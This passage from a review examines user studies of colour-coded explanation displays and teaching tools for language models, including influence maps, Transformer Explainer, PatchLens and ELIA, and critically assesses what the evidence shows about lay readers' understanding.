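In one example, GPT-4o mini is asked whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who loves steak but doesn't eat raw meat. The model correctly answers no. When the user first colours whole sentences, the two darkest contain the relevant facts but also a lot of other text. After the user separates phrases such as "signature and only dish", the colours mark the facts themselves. The tool also checks each map by removing the highest-scoring pieces first and measuring how quickly the model's answer changes. Separating the phrases raised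 the map's score on this measure from 0.77 to 0.96.

Boyle and colleagues conclude that the model followed the correct reasoning. The map supports only the weaker claim that these phrases affected the answer, not that the model combined them as a person would. Similarly, a darkly coloured "Dallas" would not show that a model had used Texas as an intermediate step to reach "Austin".

Ten people tried the tool, none of whom had worked with influence maps before. Six had experience with machine learning and four did not. They rated it on a scale from 1 to 7.

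| Statement | Novices | People with machine-learning experience |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to use | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Easy to learn | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Helps in understanding the language model | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Would like to use it frequently | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The novices struggled with the tool and did not much want to keep using it, yet they gave it the higher rating for understanding. The researchers did not test what the novices had understood, and four people are too few to support any conclusion about lay readers.

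In a second stage, four experts compared the participants' maps with those from two automatic methods and chose the most helpful of each set of three. They picked the participants' maps 64% of the time, well above the third expected by chance. These maps may have been better, or they may have matched the experts' idea of how the text should be divided. A user can also keep regrouping the words until the colours match what they already believe. The tool's removal test gives some protection against this, because a map that leaves out influential words should score badly.

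### Helpful highlights and wrong answers

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) tested whether colours help people notice that an answer is wrong, which the experiments discussed so far did not. The 136 online participants seem to have been closer to lay readers than the experts in most of those studies were. Each person read eight short passages, each with a question and an answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Four answers were wrong, but participants did not know how many to expect. The AI was a version of BERT that answers questions by copying words from the passage, so it was much simpler than a current chatbot.

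Some participants saw highlights from a gradient-based method, either integrated gradients or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Others saw highlights that people had made in an earlier part of the study to explain their own answers. For comparison, one group saw only the answer highlighted in the passage, and another saw no highlights. The researchers told everyone that an AI had produced both the answers and the explanations.

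| Highlights | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2% |
| The answer only | 71.7% |
| Made by people | 71.9% |
| LRP | 72.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |

Participants rated the human highlights as clearly more helpful than those from either method (by 1.2 points out of 5 for integrated gradients), but not significantly more helpful than a highlight on the answer alone. The highlights they preferred did not lead to better judgments. Each group had only about 15 people, so the differences in the table could be due to chance, but there is no sign that any of the highlights improved judgments compared with plain text.

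One question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The right answer was "Khagan", but the AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The passage also says that he was "posthumously declared" the founder of that dynasty, and the LRP map highlighted those two words. A reader could easily take this as support for the answer. The map pointed to the relevant part of the passage, but the reader still had to notice that "founder" is not a title.

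Across all groups, including others that saw written explanations, participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. People who trusted the AI more tended to judge fewer answers correctly (correlation −0.38), as did people who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). Pafla and colleagues see a dilemma because a good explanation of a wrong answer may persuade people to accept it.

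That is plausible, but these correlations don't establish it. Someone inclined to believe the AI will probably praise its explanations and also accept more of its mistakes, even if the explanations have no effect. The result also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Half the answers in this experiment were wrong, which favoured distrustful participants. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the most trusting participants might have scored best.

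Human and machine highlights are also harder to compare because the human highlights accompanied people's answers and the machine highlights accompanied BERT's, so the groups did not always judge the same mistakes. The human highlights for wrong answers came from people who had misunderstood the passage, so the highlights supported the misunderstanding and may have made it more convincing.

Pafla and colleagues suspect that readers judge a map by whether it marks the words they would have marked themselves. They noticed themselves doing this while preparing the study. Consistent with this idea, participants rated human highlights as better than those from integrated gradients only when the answer was right. If the researchers are right, readers treat a map that matches their own choices as accurate when it may only be plausible. They recommend that designers present such maps as an aid for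 navigating a text, not as explanations. The study's passages had no more than 175 words, so highlights might save more time in a long report.

### What is missing for chatbots

In their perception experiments, Schuff, Jacovi and their colleagues tested whether people read the shades correctly. The other studies measured different kinds of benefit, and most recorded only people's opinions.

| Study | Participants | Liking | Feeling of understanding | Predicting the model | Judging answers |
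|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carvallo and colleagues | 5 medical experts | Helpfulness, workload | – | – | – |
| Dong and colleagues | 61 students | Readability, overview | Whether the display seemed to reflect the model | – | – |
| Feldhus and colleagues | 10 people with a background in computational linguistics | Helpfulness, ease | – | Guessing the model's category | – |
| Boyle and colleagues | 10 people, 4 of them novices, then 4 experts | Ease of use, preferred map | Whether the tool seemed to help | – | – |
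| Pafla and colleagues | 136 online participants | Helpfulness, quality, satisfaction | – | – | Telling right answers from wrong |

Pruthi and colleagues' test of manipulated attention maps is closest to the column on predicting the model, because participants had to say whether the model had used gender.

Only Pafla and colleagues measured whether people judged answers better, and they used influence scores for a model that copies text. The attention displays in the table explained older models. Only Boyle and colleagues' tool explained a modern generative model. SAVIS shows attention in a generative model, but Seo and colleagues do not report the backgrounds of the people who compared it with other tools. A brief search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 in which lay readers use an attention display of a generative model.

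Research on how people judge chatbots has looked more at the text of the answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual questions. The study identified three features of an answer that seemed likely to affect whether people relied on it: its explanations, its sources and any inconsistencies. A second experiment varied these features. Readers can examine all three in ordinary language, without knowing about attention or gradients.

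Results from experiments that use passages may also not apply well to answers that a chatbot gives from memory. In Pafla and colleagues' experiment, a highlight could lead the reader to a sentence in the passage that confirmed or refuted the answer. The prompt "The capital of Australia is" contains no such sentence, so a reader who didn't already know the capital would have to look it up.

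## Do these displays teach people how language models work?

Learning how a language model works is a different aim from judging its answers. The people in the car experiment who asked again about a red number didn't need to know what a token was. A teaching tool can also take half an hour to use, whereas readers need to understand a coloured word in a chatbot's answer much faster.

### Experimenting with a small model

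Cho and colleagues built Transformer Explainer for people who know little about how AI produces text. It runs GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, in the learner's browser. When the learner types some text and presses a button, the display splits the text into tokens and shows coloured bands flowing from them through the attention heads and feed-forward layers to a list of candidates for the next token. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the learner can press the button again to generate another.

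Most of the colours only distinguish parts of the model. Queries are blue, keys are red, and the attention weights calculated from them are purple. The tool shows one head in one layer at a time. When the learner opens a head, an animation shows how its weights are calculated, and pointing at a square in the resulting grid displays that square's value.

The learner can also move a temperature slider and watch the probabilities change. In the developers' example, "visualize", the most likely of five candidates, has a probability of 73% at a low temperature and 22% at a high one. The second most likely, "create", goes from 16% to 21%. The slider changes how often the software picks a less likely token, but the model's ranking of the tokens stays the same.

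Cho and colleagues wanted this to replace the popular idea of temperature as a "creativity" control, but one participant still praised the sliders for showing "how much creativity I want it to have".

### Seven questions after 45 minutes

In a first usability test, 145 people tried both the tool and a blog post, and 74% preferred the tool. Some did not know where to look first, so the developers added a 20-step guide.

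The main study compared the finished tool with two popular ways of learning the same material. Cho and colleagues recruited 90 people online who rated their familiarity with generative AI as low and wanted to know more about it. Thirty used the tool, 30 read an illustrated blog post about GPT-2, and 30 watched videos from the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown. The researchers cut the blog post and videos down to the topics the tool covers. Participants had up to 45 minutes, then answered seven multiple-choice questions from memory on topics such as why a layer has several attention heads and how temperature affects the text.

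Tool users got 73.3% of the answers right, or about five out of seven. The blog post and video groups both scored significantly lower (p = 0.021 for each comparison). Tool users did significantly better than the blog post group on next-token probabilities, and significantly better than the video group on the overall structure of the model. They also scored higher than both groups on attention, but these differences fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). Tool users did comparatively badly on feed-forward layers, the only topic without its own interactive elements.

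This is the best evidence that such a display can teach lay readers something, but it has limits. Participants took no quiz beforehand, so the study compares what the groups knew at the end, not how much each had learned. They also took no follow-up quiz weeks later. The researchers tested only whether the tool did better than the other resources, not whether it did worse. They excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, for reasons such as spending too little time on the material or rushing through the quiz. These exclusions left a motivated group, and could have affected the comparison if people gave up on one resource more often than on the others.

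The questions also covered the parts of the model and what they do. A person could answer all seven correctly and still believe that the darkest word in an attention display caused the model's output.

### Changing the model's numbers by hand

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that also lets learners intervene in the model. The tool shows a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the word closest to the model's numbers at that point, with darker shading for a higher probability. The learner can drag a cell from one prompt's grid to another's. In the paper's example, the model normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but it answers "Paris" after the learner drags in a cell from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Researchers use the same kind of swap to find where a model holds information about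 a country, but they normally have to write code for it.

The study compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer in 61 non-experts. It found no clear difference in what participants knew afterwards, but it also could not show that the tools were equally good. PatchLens users reported less mental effort, and when they had difficulties, they blamed the interface more than the subject.

In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 people wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 in the Transformer Explainer group. This is surprising because participants in Cho and colleagues' study had rated typing their own text as one of the most useful features. The instructions may explain the difference, since each unit of the PatchLens tutorial suggests that learners try their own prompt. Writing more prompts did not lead to a detectable gain in knowledge.

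Lincroft and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Zhao and others that should lower expectations of interactive tools. Participants hid a word in a sentence and watched a language model's guesses change as they edited the words around it. Similar interactive lessons improved understanding of three other topics, such as fairness, but scores on language models fell in every group, including among people who had no lesson. The lesson therefore probably didn't cause the drop, though it didn't prevent it.

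### Replaying newer models

Transformer Explainer can run live because its model, GPT-2 small, is tiny. The web application *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) instead replays stored runs of five open models, including Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and GPT-2. Learners choose a prepared prompt and play, pause or step through an animation, but they cannot type a new prompt.

Two of the application's four views show a model generating text, one in outline and one in detail. The other two show training, in which the model's prediction is compared with the actual next token. Transformer Explainer omits training, although training helps explain why a model produces text that is likely but not necessarily true. The application works in English, Czech, French, Ukrainian and Chinese, so a class could also compare how a tokeniser divides different languages.

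Kasner and Dušek think that Transformer Explainer suits more technical audiences and that lay people need something simpler. They may be right, but they have not tested whether people learn more from their own tool. They showed early versions to high-school students at open days and similar events and got "generally positive" feedback. This feedback is a reason to try the tool in a classroom, but it does not show what the students learned.

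### Explanations written by a second model

Another way to simplify a technical display is to have an AI describe it. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a tool, ELIA, and uses it to analyse OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters. ELIA shows influence scores in a heat map, compares the prompt with known types of task on a second page, and traces features through the layers on a third. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, generates an explanation of each chart in ordinary language, using the chart and the data behind it.

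Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried ELIA and answered three multiple-choice questions about each of its pages. Those with little experience of language models got 95% right, those with some got 98%, and those with the most got 100%. The correlation between experience and score was not significant (0.30, p = 0.23), and Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the tool reduced the barriers for beginners.

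The data don't support much of that conclusion. Even the beginners averaged only about half a mistake each, so the questions were too easy to reveal a gap between them and the others. With only 18 participants, a correlation of 0.30 doesn't rule out a real difference. Nobody used the charts without the written explanations, so the study can't show that the explanations helped. Computer science students who are new to language models are also far from typical lay readers.

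The students gave the influence heat map a median rating of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest in the study. Heat maps may be less familiar than designers assume. At a workshop Lincroft and colleagues held for 13 philosophy graduate students, ten said they were "slightly" or "not at all" familiar with heat maps.

ELIA also checks its own explanations. Qwen splits each one into separate claims, which a program compares with the data from the analysis.

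| Page | Claims that passed the check |
|---|---|
| Influence heat map | 86.8–91.8%, depending on the method |
| Types of task | 91.7–100%, depending on the chart |
| Features traced through the layers | 96.0–97.8%, depending on the view |

For the heat maps, 23 of 204 claims failed, or about one in nine. Some of the claims that passed are also unreliable. For a prompt about the capital of France, one claim was that the word "of" had connected "capital" to "France" and so ensured that the model produced "Paris". ELIA marked this as verified because the average influence score of "of" was above a threshold. The score supports the claim that "of" had some influence, but not the explanation of how. For more abstract claims, Qwen itself judges whether they fit the data, and in one case the stated reason was that the justification was "plausible". A beginner who sees the word "verified" can't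 easily tell whether the data confirm a claim or it is only plausible.

### Knowing, and feeling that one knows

People overrate their understanding of complicated things, a tendency Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices and natural phenomena, then to explain how these worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. One cause is that people who can name the parts of something tend to think they know how it works. Language models come with many names to learn, such as "token", "attention head" and "layer".

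Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether coloured explanations produce the same illusion. Participants saw a table of loan applications with an AI's estimate of the risk that each borrower would fail to pay. Cells were red if they raised the estimate and blue if they lowered it, with stronger colours for larger effects. Forty people recruited through a university took part with a researcher present on a video call, and 107 people with degrees did so online alone. Most had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points.

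| When they rated their understanding | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the AI's estimates without colours | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the colours | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight questions about what it would estimate | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many they had got right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The colours made the online group feel that they understood the AI better, but on average they answered only 2.7 of the eight questions correctly. Guessing would be expected to give 1.9, and the group who had a researcher with them averaged 2.9. Having to write an explanation was enough to lower that second group's ratings of their own understanding. The online group spent less time on each task and stayed confident until they saw their results, when their rating fell below the one they had given before seeing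 any colours.

Some of that last drop is a sensible reaction to a bad score. The AI was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it used seven facts about each borrower, so the numbers don't carry over to language models. But participants also had trouble working out general rules from a few examples, as each row of colours explained only one estimate. That problem probably does carry over, because a reader who has looked at the colours on three chatbot answers also has only a few examples, and the system is far more complicated.

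People's opinions of explanations can also conflict with their test results. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people found an explanation of the AI's actual workings easier to understand than influence scores, but did better on a test of understanding when given the influence scores.

In Cho and colleagues' study, people who used Transformer Explainer scored higher on a quiz than people who watched videos, although the video group rated their understanding about as highly. The researchers suspect that a smooth story made the videos seem clearer than they were. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5 but admitted to having forgotten the details by the time of the quiz. A user of the tool was more modest, comparing their new picture of the model to "a children's drawing of the solar system in crayon".

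Still, a multiple-choice quiz only requires people to recognise a good explanation, and the illusion tends to fade when they have to produce one. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) reports a study in which 162 first-year students at a Finnish university explained in their own words why language models sometimes write strange or incorrect text, both before and after a hands-on homework task. The researchers sorted the answers into eight kinds of explanation to describe how students think, not to measure what each had learned. However, the same open questions could show whether users of a colour display can explain an error.

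A good lesson can make people less confident. After the workshop, the philosophy students who had been most confident at the start felt less able to explain how models produce text. Lincroft and colleagues see this as a correction, because the same students were making competent observations about the model. If only confidence had been measured, the workshop would have looked like a failure.

### From GPT-2 to a current assistant

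Cho and colleagues chose GPT-2 because it is fast, well known and similar in structure to later models. Later models also split text into tokens and predict the next one, but many new models handle attention differently, so the attention grid describes them less well.

GPT-2 can also give learners the wrong idea of how accurate current models are on simple facts. Someone who types "The capital of France is" into Transformer Explainer is using the same small model that gave "Paris" such a low probability in Lv and colleagues' experiments. They may wrongly conclude that chatbots are unlikely to name the capital of France correctly.

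Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2, which has had none of the further training that turns a model into an assistant and changes its probabilities. Users who press the tool's button a few times can see each new token become part of the input for the next. The tool doesn't show why working through a problem at length can help a reasoning model reach a better answer, because GPT-2 was never trained to do this.

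Tools such as web search change the explanation of an answer even more. PatchLens teaches that a model can draw only on its trained settings and the text in its prompt. This is still true of each step in an assistant, but that text can now include web pages as well as what the user typed. If an assistant copies "Canberra" from a web page, a learner who has seen only GPT-2 might wrongly think the answer came from the model's trained settings.

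Several of the philosophy students doubted that what they had seen applied to their own questions, because the workshop used a base model rather than an assistant. Lincroft and colleagues responded with introductory slides that explain the difference. PatchLens also offers much larger models than GPT-2, some of them trained to chat, but they lack the memory and tools of a commercial assistant. Kasner and Dušek plan to add views of the later stages of training.

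Cho and colleagues did not test whether people could apply what they had learned to another system. A study could test this by giving learners half an hour with GPT-2 and then asking them, for example, to predict whether a current assistant will word an answer the same way twice, or to explain how it could know about something that happened this morning.
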